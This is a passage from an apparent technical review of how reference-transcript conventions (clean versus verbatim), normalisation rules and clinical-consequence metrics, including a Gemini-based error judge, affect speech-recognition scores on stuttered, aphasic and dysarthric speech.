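Conversely, a recogniser that wrote all 11 tokens correctly would have a word error rate of 0% against the verbatim reference but 83% against the clean one, because five of its tokens would count as insertions against a six-word reference. In Toyin and colleagues' test of 11 recognisers, the choice of reference changed which one ranked first.

The six-word version is enough for a relative who wants to know what the man said about the picture, but it leaves out much that his pathologist could use. The missing tokens show that he broke off twice on the same word and chose a wrong word close in meaning to the right one. They also show that he noticed the error and fixed it, which is encouraging because it means he can monitor his own speech. His utterance length is six words in either version, because CLAN normally skips the coded material when it computes length.

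### What a verbatim transcript misses

Even a faithful transcript in ordinary spelling misses much of stuttering. Lea and colleagues had annotators mark every disfluency in recordings from 41 people with moderate or severe stuttering. They found part-word repetitions in 58.6% of the recordings, blocks in 38.7% and prolongations in 36.4%. A verbatim transcript can show a repetition as "b- b- boy", but it has no standard way to show a silent block or a stretched vowel, so someone who heard the speech has to mark them.

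The duration of stutters also matters. The Stuttering Severity Instrument, a widely used clinical test, requires the clinician to mark where each stutter begins and ends, according to *Cripping AI*. A transcript without time stamps does not give that information. Toyin and colleagues asked survey respondents about tools that report only whether a recording contains stuttering and tools that also show when and where it occurs. Among those who expressed a clear view, about 80% of the pathologists and 65% of the people who stutter favoured the more detailed kind. For locating and timing stutters, a timeline of events may be more useful than any transcript.

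People also disagree about what they hear. Sridhar re-examined 2,621 three-second clips from SEP-28K, a popular collection of stuttered speech, and changed the labels on 653 of them, or about 25%, even though Sridhar and Wu had favoured clips on which all the original annotators agreed. The original annotators' most common error was to mistake ordinary hesitation for stuttering, for example by labelling a long, thoughtful "ummmm" as a prolongation.

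Sridhar's labels are also open to dispute. When he and Wu listened to one clip together for *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, he heard a brief block in the middle of a repetition and she did not. Annotators also sometimes disagreed on the number of rapid repetitions. A WER calculated against a verbatim reference would count some of these differences as the recogniser's mistakes.

Some stuttering is inaudible. *Cripping AI* points out that a speaker can sound fluent by switching away from every word that would cause a block. This is one reason clinicians dispute severity scores based on counting disfluencies. These scores measure what a listener can observe, which may be a small part of what the speaker goes through.

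The argument for verbatim transcripts is strongest for features that a listener can spell, such as repeated words, fillers, fragments and wrong words. For blocks, prolongations and visible effort, the clinician needs the recording and sometimes a video.

### Keeping both versions

A clinic has to choose between clean and verbatim transcripts only if one of them must serve every purpose. Otherwise, it could keep both. Making a clean transcript from a verbatim one is much easier than the reverse, because restoring deleted words requires the recording.

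The guidelines in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* allow one annotated file to produce both a clean and a verbatim transcript. If a speaker repeats the start of "prepare", the annotator writes `[pr-pr-pr-]/sprepare`, where the brackets enclose the extra sounds and `/s` labels them as a sound repetition. Deleting the brackets, their contents and the label gives the clean version, "prepare", while deleting only the brackets and the label gives the verbatim version, "pr-pr-pr-prepare".

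Without such marks, cleaning takes judgement. A program can drop "um" and "b-" from the sentence about the boy with a simple rule. "Cupcake cookie" is harder, because it could be the name of a biscuit. Repeated words raise the same problem, since a patient who says "very, very tired" probably repeats the word on purpose.

Park recommends producing two transcripts for language teaching, a clean one for the learner to read and a verbatim one for the software that gives feedback. The post is an argument from a company that builds such products and includes no measurements, but the same division would suit a clinic. The patient's letter and the doctor's note could come from the clean transcript, while the speech-language pathologist works from the verbatim one.

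Mei and colleagues suggest that a doctor diagnosing aphasia, like a speech-language pathologist, may prefer a transcript that keeps repeated words and phrases. Cleaning hardly matters when a patient comes in with a sore knee, but if the reason for the visit is trouble finding words, a scribe that tidies the patient's sentences removes evidence before the doctor reads the draft. Once the clinic has deleted the audio and transcript, as English guidance typically expects, nobody can recover what the cleaning removed.

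The software company usually chooses between a clean and a verbatim transcript, and users may not know which it chose. When Mei and colleagues ran six commercial services in October 2023, most removed fillers by default. Amazon's service kept fillers and fragments, and Whisper sometimes dropped repeated words. Researchers are often unclear about their choice too. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues reviewed 228 papers on stuttered speech and found that about 59% of those on speech recognition aimed at clean text, mostly without saying so. In about 7% of the papers mainly about recognising stuttered speech, they could not tell which kind of transcript the researchers wanted.

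### Systems that let the user choose

Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) argue in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* that recognisers such as Whisper can already produce both clean and verbatim transcripts but lack a setting to choose between them. Whisper learned from recordings whose transcripts sometimes kept every "um" and sometimes left them out, with no label to show which convention applied. It therefore learned both styles, and the surrounding sounds and words can influence which one it uses.

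To test this, the researchers trained versions of Whisper on different mixtures of verbatim and clean transcripts. When between 15% and 85% of the training transcripts were verbatim, the models included some disfluencies and left out others, and users could not control which. The standard Whisper model is unstable in a similar way. The two most different of its ten candidate transcripts typically differed by about 15% of their characters for meeting recordings with disfluencies, compared with zero for clear read speech.

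Their solution is a set of mode tags. A tag is an invented word that the software places at the start of the transcript, before the decoder has written anything, so that it influences every later choice:

P(words | sound, tag) = P(word 1 | sound, tag) × P(word 2 | sound, tag, word 1) × …

The researchers taught the model what the tags mean by training it on paired transcripts. They took recordings, mostly of meetings and conversations, that already had verbatim transcripts and used GPT-4o to produce a clean version of each transcript. During training, the software picks one of the two modes at random, puts that mode's tags at the start and trains the model to produce the matching transcript. Over time, the model is trained on the same audio with both sets of tags. Because the audio is identical, only the tags indicate whether the transcript should include an "um".

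The researchers measured the result with an F1 score for disfluencies, which combines the share of real disfluencies that the system wrote down with the share of the disfluencies it wrote down that were real.

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses)

If a recording has ten disfluencies and the system writes eight, six of which are correct, it has made two false alarms and four misses. Its F1 is 12 / 18, or 67%.

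Wagner and colleagues first froze the model's 764 million existing weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and trained only the entries for 27 new vocabulary items, including the tags. In the second stage, they also trained the decoder. All the verbatim training data were in English, so the German results show whether the switch carries over to another language.

| Version of Whisper | Disfluency F1, English | Disfluency F1, German |
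|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 12% | 10% |
| Existing weights frozen, new vocabulary trained | 53% | 79% |
| Decoder also trained, with tags | 91% | 94% |
| Decoder also trained, without tags | 81% | 60% |

The rise from 10% to 79% in German is good evidence that the model could already detect many disfluencies, because the part that processes sound had not changed. The new vocabulary also included standard symbols for "uh", "um" and noises such as laughter, so some of the gain might come from having a consistent way to write them. But the German F1 for repeated words, which need no new symbols, also rose from 4% to 83%.

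With the decoder trained and the tags set to clean, the model had a lower error rate against clean English references than unmodified Whisper (9.4% versus 14.2%).

These results call for some caution because all three researchers work for nyra labs, an Austrian speech technology company, and compared their model with other companies' products. They have released their models, data and evaluation code, so others can check the scores. The test recordings are a bigger problem for clinical use, because they don't show how well the system picks up disfluencies in patients. The German set consists of 202 utterances that the researchers recorded themselves, with deliberate disfluencies that they acknowledge may sound less natural than real ones. The English set is a studio recording of a single speaker.

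The system also scored lowest on broken-off words, which a pathologist might most need to see. In English, its F1 for them was only 43% even after the decoder was trained, compared with 90% for fillers and 87% for repetitions. It nearly always wrote something where a word had broken off, but often not in a form that counted as a fragment. The researchers report no separate score for self-corrected wrong words such as "cupcake", and they count an uncorrected one as ordinary speech. High scores for disfluencies therefore don't show that the system preserves the errors of aphasia, and only diagnostic studies can show whether such transcripts lead to the right assessment.

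Two other features could help in a clinic. The first estimates when each word starts and ends. On FluencyBank recordings, it was off by about a tenth of a second on average, which is close enough to measure a long repetition but not a very brief one. The second, called "verbatimize", takes a recording and an existing clean transcript and puts the disfluencies back. In a test on meetings with unusual names and technical terms, it preserved 96% of the rare words, compared with 7% when the model used the audio alone. A clinic that had corrected the drug names in a clean transcript could in principle get a verbatim version without correcting them again, provided it still had the recording.

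Other developers already offer some of this. Reverb, from the transcription company Rev, has a sliding setting for how verbatim its output should be. It works only in English and had an F1 of 86% in Wagner and colleagues' test. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues recommend that developers build systems that can produce both kinds of transcript, and that publishers of speech collections supply both where they can. Until someone tests these settings on patients' speech, a pathologist who uses one should check its verbatim output against the recording before counting anything in it.

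## The case for judging errors by clinical consequence

WER counts the words the recogniser got wrong, whether the reference is clean or verbatim. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) argue in *WER is Unaware* that this is the wrong test for medical conversations, and that an error should be judged by whether it changes what a clinician believes about the patient.

In their example, a patient says "there is some extra bleeding" and the recogniser writes "there isn't some extra bleeding". One of the five words is wrong:

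WER = (1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 20%

Dropping the word "some" would also give a WER of 20%, but it wouldn't mislead anyone. In a 50-word answer, the reversed "is" would add only 2 percentage points to the WER.

A transcript with a low WER can therefore contain many misleading errors. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* found that Google's NotebookLM got only 3.3% of words wrong but made about 19 errors of meaning per consultation. Medical terms accounted for about one in seven word errors and three in seven errors of meaning. Atiku and colleagues report that confusing left with right, a one-word error, is among the most common recognition errors in radiology.

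Researchers have already tried to weigh errors by severity. Whetten and Kennington (2023, *Evaluating and Improving Automatic Speech Recognition using Severity*) tested severity measures using five recognisers and simulated consultations, and found that the measures captured features of errors that WER misses. Ellis and colleagues had clinicians rate recognition errors, then checked existing metrics against the ratings.

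### What the clinicians rated

The study used 298 patient utterances that speech recognisers had transcribed with at least one error. Google's Chirp transcribed 123 of them, from real follow-up calls between cataract surgery patients and an automated voice agent. Deepgram's Nova-3 transcribed the other 175, from mock general-practice consultations.

Two ophthalmologists compared the patient's words with the recogniser's transcript, with a few earlier turns of the conversation for context. They had to decide whether reading only the transcript would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. The examples below come from their instructions.

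| Label | Effect on the clinician's understanding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | "just a bit gritty" becomes "just bit gritty that's all" |
| 1 | Change with minimal clinical impact | An occasional smoker who doesn't vape appears to vape |
| 2 | Change with significant clinical impact | "it's not painful, just a bit gritty" becomes "it's painful" |

The ophthalmologists gave the same label 79% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance, was 0.54:

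κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply a chance agreement of about 54%, which is high because most of the errors were harmless. Most disagreements between the two raters were over whether an error had no impact or minimal impact. The raters then met and agreed on a final label for each utterance.

Ellis and colleagues compared those labels with 28 existing metrics. Some count edits, as WER does. Others, such as BLEU from machine translation and ROUGE from summarisation, measure how many words or runs of words two texts share. A third group uses neural networks to estimate whether two texts mean the same thing.

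A perfect transcript scores 1. The table shows how much lower the average score was for transcripts with a significant error than for harmless ones. It also gives Kendall's tau (signs omitted), which measures how well two rankings agree, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for full agreement.

| Metric | What it compares | Drop in average score | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | Words | 0.15 | 0.21 |
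| Character error rate | Letters | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| BLEU-4 | Runs of up to four words | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared sequence of words | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of words in context | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| SeMaScore | Similarity of segments, plus errors | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| NLI XSmall | Whether each text implies the other | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Tau is the fairer comparison, because the metrics spread their scores differently. With only three labels, many utterances tie, so the usual form of tau cannot reach 1 even for a perfect metric, but 0.21 is still weak. The best metric, at 0.42, tests whether one text follows logically from the other, so it makes sense that it detects reversed meanings more often. Training the metric BLEURT on medical notes barely helped, raising its tau from 0.37 to 0.38.

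The researchers left out every utterance that the recogniser got completely right and deliberately added some with error rates of 40% or more. This selection made WER look like a worse measure of clinical harm, because perfect transcripts are harmless by definition. The study shows that WER is poor at identifying dangerous errors, but not that it is useless for comparing recognisers. A recogniser that gets 5% of words wrong will probably mislead clinicians less often than one that gets 30% wrong.

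### Where semantic scores fail

BERTScore uses a neural network to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. For every word in the reference, the software finds the most similar word in the output and averages these similarities to get R. It does the same in the other direction to get P, then combines the two:

BERTScore = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

SeMaScore matches segments of the two texts and combines each pair's similarity with its error rate. Alsayegh and Masood (2026), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, explain that this combination keeps the score sensitive to recognition errors that similarity alone can miss.

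WER and BERTScore are both averages, so one serious error among many correct words makes little difference to them. In one mock consultation, a doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient said "Not throat" and then described a feeling in the lips. The recogniser wrote "not so". The clinicians rated this error as significant because the transcript no longer ruled out throat swelling, which can be a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. The WER was 12% and the BERTScore was 0.97.

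Another patient, asked about nausea, said "been feeling fine actually", which the system transcribed as "it's sitting fine actually". The clinicians rated this error harmless, but the transcript had a WER of 33% and a BERTScore of 0.89. All 28 metrics scored the dangerous transcript better than this one. Ellis and colleagues chose these two cases to illustrate their point, so the cases don't show how often such reversals happen.

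Semantic scores can also penalize differences that don't matter. In the examples from Toyin and colleagues, SeMaScore gave 0.63 to "20 percent environmental" when the reference had "twenty", but 0.70 to the transcript that wrongly placed the Callier center in Calgary. BERTScore barely penalized the numeral, giving it 0.99, but still gave 0.84 to "your your bullet" when the speaker had said "you're a bully".

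BERTScore may add little to WER on dysarthric speech. Alsayegh and Masood ran eight commercial services on the TORGO recordings and found a rank correlation of −0.95 between the two measures. Of 1,857 transcripts with at least half the words wrong, only 23 (1.2%) scored 70 or more on a version of BERTScore where a perfect match scores 100. When that many words are wrong, the meaning is usually lost. For instance, "The misguided souls have lost their way" became "The soldiers have lost", which scored 35. However, no clinician rated these transcripts, so the correlation can't show whether either measure tracks clinical harm.

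A metric that matches people's preferences may also track clinical harm poorly. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026) finds that WER is not the best predictor of which transcript people prefer, and recommends character error rate with a validated semantic metric as a second check. But in Ellis and colleagues' data, character error rate was hardly better than WER at tracking clinical harm.

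### A language model as judge

Ellis and colleagues address this problem by using a language model to imitate the clinicians' judgements. They give Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the reference transcript of a conversation and the speech recogniser's transcript, and it generates an explanation of the differences and a label of 0, 1 or 2.

The researchers tuned the model's instructions and left the model unchanged. A program called GEPA tried the instructions on three labelled examples at a time and described what had gone wrong. Gemini used this feedback to propose new instructions, and GEPA kept the versions that did best on separate examples. The model gained 1.5 points for spotting a significant error and lost 1.2 for calling one harmless. Tuning used 248 of the 298 utterances and left 50 for the final test.

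The judge matched the final label in 45 of the 50 cases (90%, 95% confidence interval 82% to 96%), with a kappa of 0.816 (0.65 to 0.93). The two clinicians' original labels matched the final ones in 94% and 80% of cases. The judge's kappa was 0.71 with one clinician and 0.50 with the other, while the clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.51. On this small test, the judge agreed with each clinician about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other, or better. It also labelled the "throat" and "sitting" examples correctly.

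The result depends heavily on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged a kappa of 0.79 over five runs. With the same instructions, GPT-5 scored 0.46 and a small Llama model scored 0.14. Gemini had an advantage because it had helped write the instructions. Still, a hospital that switched to another model would have to validate the judge again.

Studies of general speech give the approach some support. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best language models matched human judgements of transcripts better than WER, character error rate and semantic scores did. In *WAXAL* (2026), a judge's ratings of how well Akan and Amharic transcripts preserved meaning correlated at 0.71 with native speakers' ratings over 99 samples. *Beyond WER* (2026) tested how well 18 models sorted errors into types, and the best agreed with human labels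 on 83.8% of 210 samples. The researchers used this sorting only for diagnosis, not to support their main results.

A judge may also give different answers to the same question. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) reduces this problem by swapping the order of the texts and combining several rounds of judgement. In *SITAR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model only to help label training examples, then train a much smaller model that always gives the same pair of texts the same score.

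SITAR has three levels, like the clinicians' scale, but isn't specific to medicine. An error scores 0 if only the wording changes, 1 if it changes how a listener takes the message but not the outcome, and 2 if it changes the outcome, with steps of a third for borderline cases. The worst error sets the base score for the transcript, and the number of errors adds less than a third of a point. One serious error therefore outweighs any number of trivial ones, which isn't always true under WER.

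### How far the evidence goes

The case against WER is more convincing than the case for this particular judge. The test set had only 50 utterances, and both clinicians were eye specialists, though more than half of the full set came from general practice. The study didn't look at disordered speech. The judge's tuned instructions include a rule about patients' plans for surgery on their other eye, which suggests they were fitted closely to cataract calls. They also class a change from "once a day" to "twice a day" as potentially minor, which many doctors would dispute if the patient were describing a blood thinner dose.

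Six of the ten authors work for Ufonia, the company behind the voice agent in the cataract calls. The team released its code and the labelled mock consultations but can't share the calls, so outsiders can check only part of the result. Gemini also drafted the reference transcripts for the calls, and people then corrected them. If Gemini had tidied a patient's speech and these people had missed it, neither the clinicians nor the judge would have seen a difference.

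The judge still needs a reference transcript, so evaluators must still choose between a clean and a verbatim one. A clinic couldn't use the judge to check an ordinary consultation unless someone first transcribed the recording. Audits of finished notes have a similar problem.

### When a missing "um" matters

Even this test of clinical consequence relied on a cleaning convention. Before calculating the existing metrics, Ellis and colleagues deleted 43 fillers and similar sounds from both the reference and the output. This made 20 of the 298 pairs identical, and the researchers dropped them, leaving 278. Eighteen of the 20 came from the mock consultations. The likely reason is that, according to Deepgram's *Filler words*, its software strips "uh" and "um" by default.

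Removing an "um" is harmless for most medical purposes. *Mm-hm, Uh-uh* (Tran, Latif and colleagues, 2023) examined 36 primary care visits and found 2,047 such fillers and disfluencies, none of which carried clinical information.

However, 76 other sounds did carry clinical information, such as an "mm-hm" meaning yes or an "uh-uh" meaning no. Google's medical recogniser got 94.7% of these wrong and Amazon's 98.7%, although their overall error rates were only about 12%. The errors nearly always lost the answer, but none turned a yes into a no. The 76 sounds made up 0.06% of all words, so missing all of them would barely change the WER. The researchers tested the systems in November 2021, and newer ones may do better. However, the test audio was favourable because two people read the conversations aloud in a studio.

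Filler lists can be designed to remove such answers. Ellis and colleagues adapted theirs from Speechmatics' *Formatting*, which counts "uh-huh", "uh-uh" and "mhm" as disfluencies. Their cleaning steps turn hyphens into spaces and then delete "uh", so a patient's "uh-uh" would disappear from both the reference transcript and the recogniser's output. If the recogniser had missed that "no", the metrics would not have counted the omission as an error. The clinicians rated the transcripts before this step, so it doesn't affect their labels.

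Commercial products can do the same to a live transcript. Transcription software from AssemblyAI removes fillers by default, including "mhm" and "uh-huh", though the company's *Include filler words* shows that the default depends on the model. If a doctor asks about a penicillin allergy and the patient says "mhm", the transcript may contain no answer.

The tuned judge has instructions to treat a missing "um" as having no clinical impact. That is sensible for a cataract call but wrong for a speech assessment, where an "um" can be a clinical finding.

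Judging errors one at a time is also a problem for stuttering, because clinicians grade it by counting how often it occurs. Software could delete every repetition without any single deletion changing what the patient meant. SITAR would presumably score each deletion 0, and the whole transcript would score below a third of a point on a scale that runs to about 2.3, no matter how many repetitions the software deleted.

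*Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) argues that the choice of metric should depend on what the transcript is for. Clinical consequence could still be a good test in speech-language pathology, but clinicians in that field would have to rate the errors. They would need to compare transcripts of whole speech samples with a verbatim reference and say whether the errors changed their assessment of the patient's speech.

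## How the choice of reference transcript changes test results

Replacing a clean reference transcript with a verbatim one can change a recogniser's word error rate (WER) by more than ten percentage points, even though its output stays the same. The change is much smaller if the tester also cleans the output, because both texts then lose the same kinds of words. A published error rate therefore depends on how the reference was edited and which rules the tester applied to both texts before scoring.

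### What common normalisers delete

Many testers use the text normalisation rules that OpenAI released with Whisper. The paper that introduced Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), describes them as an attempt to count an error only when a recogniser gets a word wrong, and not when it formats the word differently. The English rules have 12 steps. The main ones, in order, are:

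1. Delete anything in square brackets or parentheses.
2. Delete "hmm", "mm", "mhm", "mmm", "uh" and "um".
3. Write contractions in full, so that "won't" becomes "will not".
4. Remove punctuation, accents and most symbols.
5. Turn number words into digits, so that "ten thousand dollars" becomes "$10000".
6. Change British spellings to American ones.

OpenAI wrote a simpler "basic" set for other languages. It also deletes bracketed text, but otherwise only replaces punctuation with spaces and makes everything lower case, so it keeps every filler. Neither set removes repeated words or fragments.

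The man in the earlier example said "the b- b- boy um boy is taking the cupcake cookie", and the recogniser's six-word version had a verbatim WER of 45%. Whisper's basic rules leave that figure unchanged. Its English rules delete "um" from the reference, so four of the remaining ten words are missing and the WER is 40%. The English rules can therefore stop missing fillers from counting as errors, but missing repetitions and self-corrections still count unless someone edits them out of the reference, which would reduce the WER here to zero.

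Other testers use different filler lists. Hyperion, another speech toolkit, deletes "hmm", "uh", "ah" and "eh", according to its *Text Normalization API* documentation, so an "um" would still count. Mei and colleagues started from Whisper's rules and added 11 sounds, including "uhhuh" and "uhuh", which can mean yes and no.

The rule about brackets can remove far more than the filler list, because transcribers often put disfluencies in brackets. The Speech Accessibility Project, which collects recordings of people with speech disabilities, puts disfluencies and self-corrections in parentheses. Anyone who ran its transcripts through either set of Whisper rules would delete all of this material and unintentionally create a clean reference. Leaving bracketed text in can also spoil a test. The developer of dys-asr's *parakeet-ctc-0.6b-sapc2*, a recogniser trained on the project's recordings, withdrew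 a published WER of 13.46% because the references still contained interview prompts that were not in the audio.

Number rules can also introduce errors when a speaker repeats a number. Mei and colleagues noticed that Whisper's rules turned "one two" into "12", so they put a space between all digits. Without the spaces, a patient who said "two" twice could presumably appear to have said "22".

### What public leaderboards score

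Srivastav and colleagues' leaderboard uses rules close to Whisper's English set, so it does not penalise a missing "um". It treats repetitions less consistently. The ranking for short English recordings averages eight test sets, and the references in four of them keep at least some disfluencies. A recogniser may therefore lose marks for omitting a repeated word in those four sets and for including one in the others.

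CrisperWhisper, an earlier recogniser from Wagner and colleagues' company that writes verbatim transcripts, had a lower average word error rate on the leaderboard than Whisper large-v3 (6.7% against 7.4%), so tidier transcripts do not always get a better average.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a rival ranking. According to its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, it scores models against verbatim references and asks for a verbatim transcript when a model accepts instructions. It then deletes "uh" and "um" from both the reference and the model's transcript, so a model gets no credit for transcribing them. It does have a rule to stop a repeated number such as "twelve million twelve million" from turning into 24 million.

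Artificial Analysis (2026) found that some widely used reference transcripts did not match the audio. One reference for a European Parliament speech left out the speaker's opening "Thank you", so a recogniser that transcribed those words would have lost marks. In February, the company corrected the references for two public test sets and dropped a third set, of meeting recordings, because fixing it would have required too many judgement calls.

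Neither ranking includes a test set of disordered speech. Whisper large-v3 scored 4.2% on the February version of the company's benchmark, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. The same model did far worse on stuttered speech with either kind of reference transcript.

### Eleven recognisers on stuttered speech

Toyin and colleagues tested 11 recognisers on 3,430 samples from FluencyBank interviews with people who stutter. Each sample had a clean and a verbatim transcript. They normalised the text with Whisper's basic rules, which keep fillers and repetitions, and ran every model with its default settings. Among papers from the main speech conferences of 2020 to 2025, they found only one, by Sridhar and Wu, that had scored a recogniser against both kinds of transcript.

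The same six models took the top six places under both references, but in a different order.

| Recogniser | Design | WER against clean reference (rank) | WER against verbatim reference (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary | Encoder-decoder | 13.9% (1) | 22.0% (2) |
| Whisper large-v3 | Encoder-decoder | 16.1% (2) | 25.0% (3) |
| NVIDIA Transducer | Transducer | 23.8% (3) | 28.3% (6) |
| NVIDIA FastConformer | CTC | 25.6% (4) | 25.5% (4) |
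| NVIDIA CTC | CTC | 27.4% (5) | 17.2% (1) |
| NVIDIA QuartzNet | CTC | 30.8% (6) | 28.1% (5) |

NVIDIA's CTC model transcribes many of the repetitions it detects. Those words are correct against the verbatim reference but count as insertions against the clean one, so the model's error rate is 17.2% with the verbatim reference and 27.4% with the clean one. Canary's text decoder tends to produce fluent sentences, which helps when it is scored against the clean reference, but the words it leaves out count as deletions against the verbatim one.

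The clearest evidence that model design matters is the comparison between NVIDIA's CTC model and its transducer, which have the same type of encoder. A transducer also uses the text it has already produced, but it uses only the audio up to the current moment. The transducer did 3.6 points better than the CTC model against the clean reference and 11.1 points worse against the verbatim one.

Toyin and colleagues add that NVIDIA trained most of its models on the same data, so the training data alone cannot explain the pattern. That argument is weaker for Canary, whose training data cannot be identical to the CTC model's because Canary handles 25 languages and the CTC model handles only English.

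Two models are exceptions. FastConformer is also a CTC model, but it scored almost the same on both references. SpeechBrain's Transformer has a text decoder, but its error rate was lower against the verbatim reference (62%) than the clean one (73%). Part of that difference may arise because the error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of words in the reference, and a verbatim reference has more words. It is therefore safer to compare different recognisers against one reference than to compare one recogniser's scores on two references.

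Toyin and colleagues call the change in ranking substantial, but it comes mostly from two models, the CTC model and the transducer. The rank correlation between the two orderings of all 11 models is 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. A model that is very poor at one task is usually very poor at the other.

The reference matters a great deal, though, when choosing among the good systems. A clinic that wanted verbatim transcripts but chose Canary for its clean score would get a word error rate of 22.0% when 17.2% was available. A developer of dictation software who wanted clean transcripts but chose the system with the best verbatim score would get 27.4% instead of 13.9%.

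The best verbatim score leaves about one error for every six words. Among samples with particular kinds of stutter, more than half of the CTC model's errors were substitutions. Some of these lost the word entirely. Another was "bu" for "bur", which a speech-language pathologist might not mind, since the transcript still shows a broken-off attempt at "bureaucratic".

The choice of reference explains only part of Whisper's high error rate on stuttered speech. Its WER rose by 8.9 points when the researchers switched from clean to verbatim references. But even with clean references, its WER was 16.1%, nearly 12 points higher than on Artificial Analysis' benchmark. Some of that gap may come from the lighter normalisation or from differences between the recordings other than stuttering.

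### Cleaning both texts

Mei and colleagues found much smaller changes in an experiment on people with aphasia. They scored six commercial services on 4,342 recordings from 321 speakers, using five levels of cleaning. The first level kept the original text, the second removed fillers, and the later levels also removed fragments, then repeated single words, then repeated phrases. The table gives the mean WER per recording.

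| Service | Original | Fillers removed | Fragments also removed | Repeated words also removed | Repeated phrases also removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI | 78% | 20% | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| Google Chirp | 32% | 23% | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| OpenAI Whisper | 57% | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| AssemblyAI | 61% | 30% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Amazon | 58% | 25% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 28% | 26% | 26% | 26% |

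The main difference between the two tests is that Toyin and colleagues changed only the reference, while Mei and colleagues describe applying each level of cleaning to the service's output as well. Suppose a patient says "he he wanted to", and one service writes "he" twice while another writes it once. If the tester deletes repeated words from the reference and both outputs, both services get a perfect score. If the tester changes only the reference, the first service's repetition counts as correct against the verbatim reference and as an error against the cleaned one.

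Cleaning both texts is fairer to a service that transcribes disfluencies when the tester only cares about the other words. It also hides which services transcribed the disfluencies. The stable error rates in the right-hand columns are therefore useful for comparing dictation tools, but not for deciding which service a speech-language pathologist should use.

Mei and colleagues' figures only loosely support their report that average error rates for speakers with aphasia stayed within two percentage points across the levels of cleaning. All six services had much higher rates on the original text, and AssemblyAI's rate fell by six points between the second level and the last. Once the researchers had removed both fillers and fragments, no service's rate changed by more than three points.

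Rev AI ranked last on the original text and first after the researchers removed fillers. Fillers probably don't explain the whole change. For speakers without aphasia, removing them cut Rev AI's error rate from 42% to 10%, but very few people use fillers for a third of their words. The original texts probably also differed in formatting. For example, Rev AI's output includes speaker numbers and time stamps.

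The paper's tables show that Whisper had a lower error rate than Amazon with both the least and the most cleaning. Amazon had a significant lead only at the second level, where the researchers had removed only fillers. The paper nevertheless reports that Whisper was significantly better with minimal cleaning and that Amazon was significantly better with the most cleaning. The order of the two services did change with the cleaning, but the gap was never more than about two points.

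The researchers kept wrong words that they could spell, such as "wizardess", even in the cleanest reference. Replacing "wizardess" with a real word therefore counts as an error at every level of cleaning, so this kind of cleaning does not hide a service's overcorrection. But the researchers excluded any recording with a word they could not write in ordinary spelling. This removed some of the made-up words and sound errors typical of aphasia, so the true error rates are probably higher than those measured.

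The transcripts date from October 2023. Google has since released two newer versions of Chirp, so the ranking is out of date. The effect of the cleaning rules should not depend on the version, though.

### Separating lost words from style

Wagner and colleagues tried to measure how much of a recogniser's error rate comes from a mismatch in style. They first calculate content loss, the share of words in the clean reference that are missing from the output. Whatever remains of the WER counts as style:

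style mismatch = WER − content loss

Suppose a clean reference has 100 words. A recogniser misses four of them and transcribes six repetitions that the speaker made but the reference omits. Its WER is 10%, with four points due to lost content and six due to a difference in transcription style.

Whisper's WER for the same transcripts of a set of TED talks was 5.7% or 7.3%, depending on which reference the researchers used. The transcripts had lost 3.8% of the content in both cases, so differences in style made up a third of the lower error rate and nearly half of the higher one.

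The two references for the TED talks differed by 3.7%, and those for AMI, a collection of meeting recordings, by 12.1%. A flawless verbatim transcript of the meetings would therefore have a WER of about 12% against the clean version. Srivastav and colleagues' leaderboard includes both the TED talks and the meetings in its test sets, and the average WERs of its top ten systems were only 0.6 points apart, so differences in transcription style could easily change the order near the top.

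On the meeting recordings, about 60% of Whisper's reported error was style mismatch. That figure is best read as an upper limit, because the method counts everything except lost words as style. If the six extra words in the example had been an invented phrase instead of real repetitions, the method would still have counted them as style. The meeting transcripts may also contain plain mistakes. Artificial Analysis dropped a version of the same collection for that reason.

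In the same paper, the ranking reversed more completely than in either of the other two studies. On studio recordings of one English speaker with many disfluencies, AssemblyAI had the lowest verbatim WER of the five existing recognisers (4.9%) and the highest clean WER (21.1%). Whisper had the highest verbatim WER (10.9%) and the second-lowest clean WER (14.2%). AssemblyAI substituted 3.3% of the words in the clean reference, not much more than Whisper's 2.6%. Nearly all of AssemblyAI's other errors against the clean reference were extra words, most of which the speaker had presumably said.

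These results show how much the choice of reference can change a score when the system recognises nearly everything correctly. With real stuttering or aphasia, misrecognised words make up more of the errors.

### Taking the better of two scores

The Speech Accessibility Project ran a public competition in 2025 and did not choose between the two references at all. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, describe recordings from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, ALS (a form of motor neurone disease), cerebral palsy or stroke. Each recording had a transcript with disfluencies and self-corrections and another without them. The organisers scored the output against both and kept the lower error rate, with a maximum of 100%:

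WER for one utterance = the smallest of: WER against the verbatim reference, WER against the clean reference, 100%

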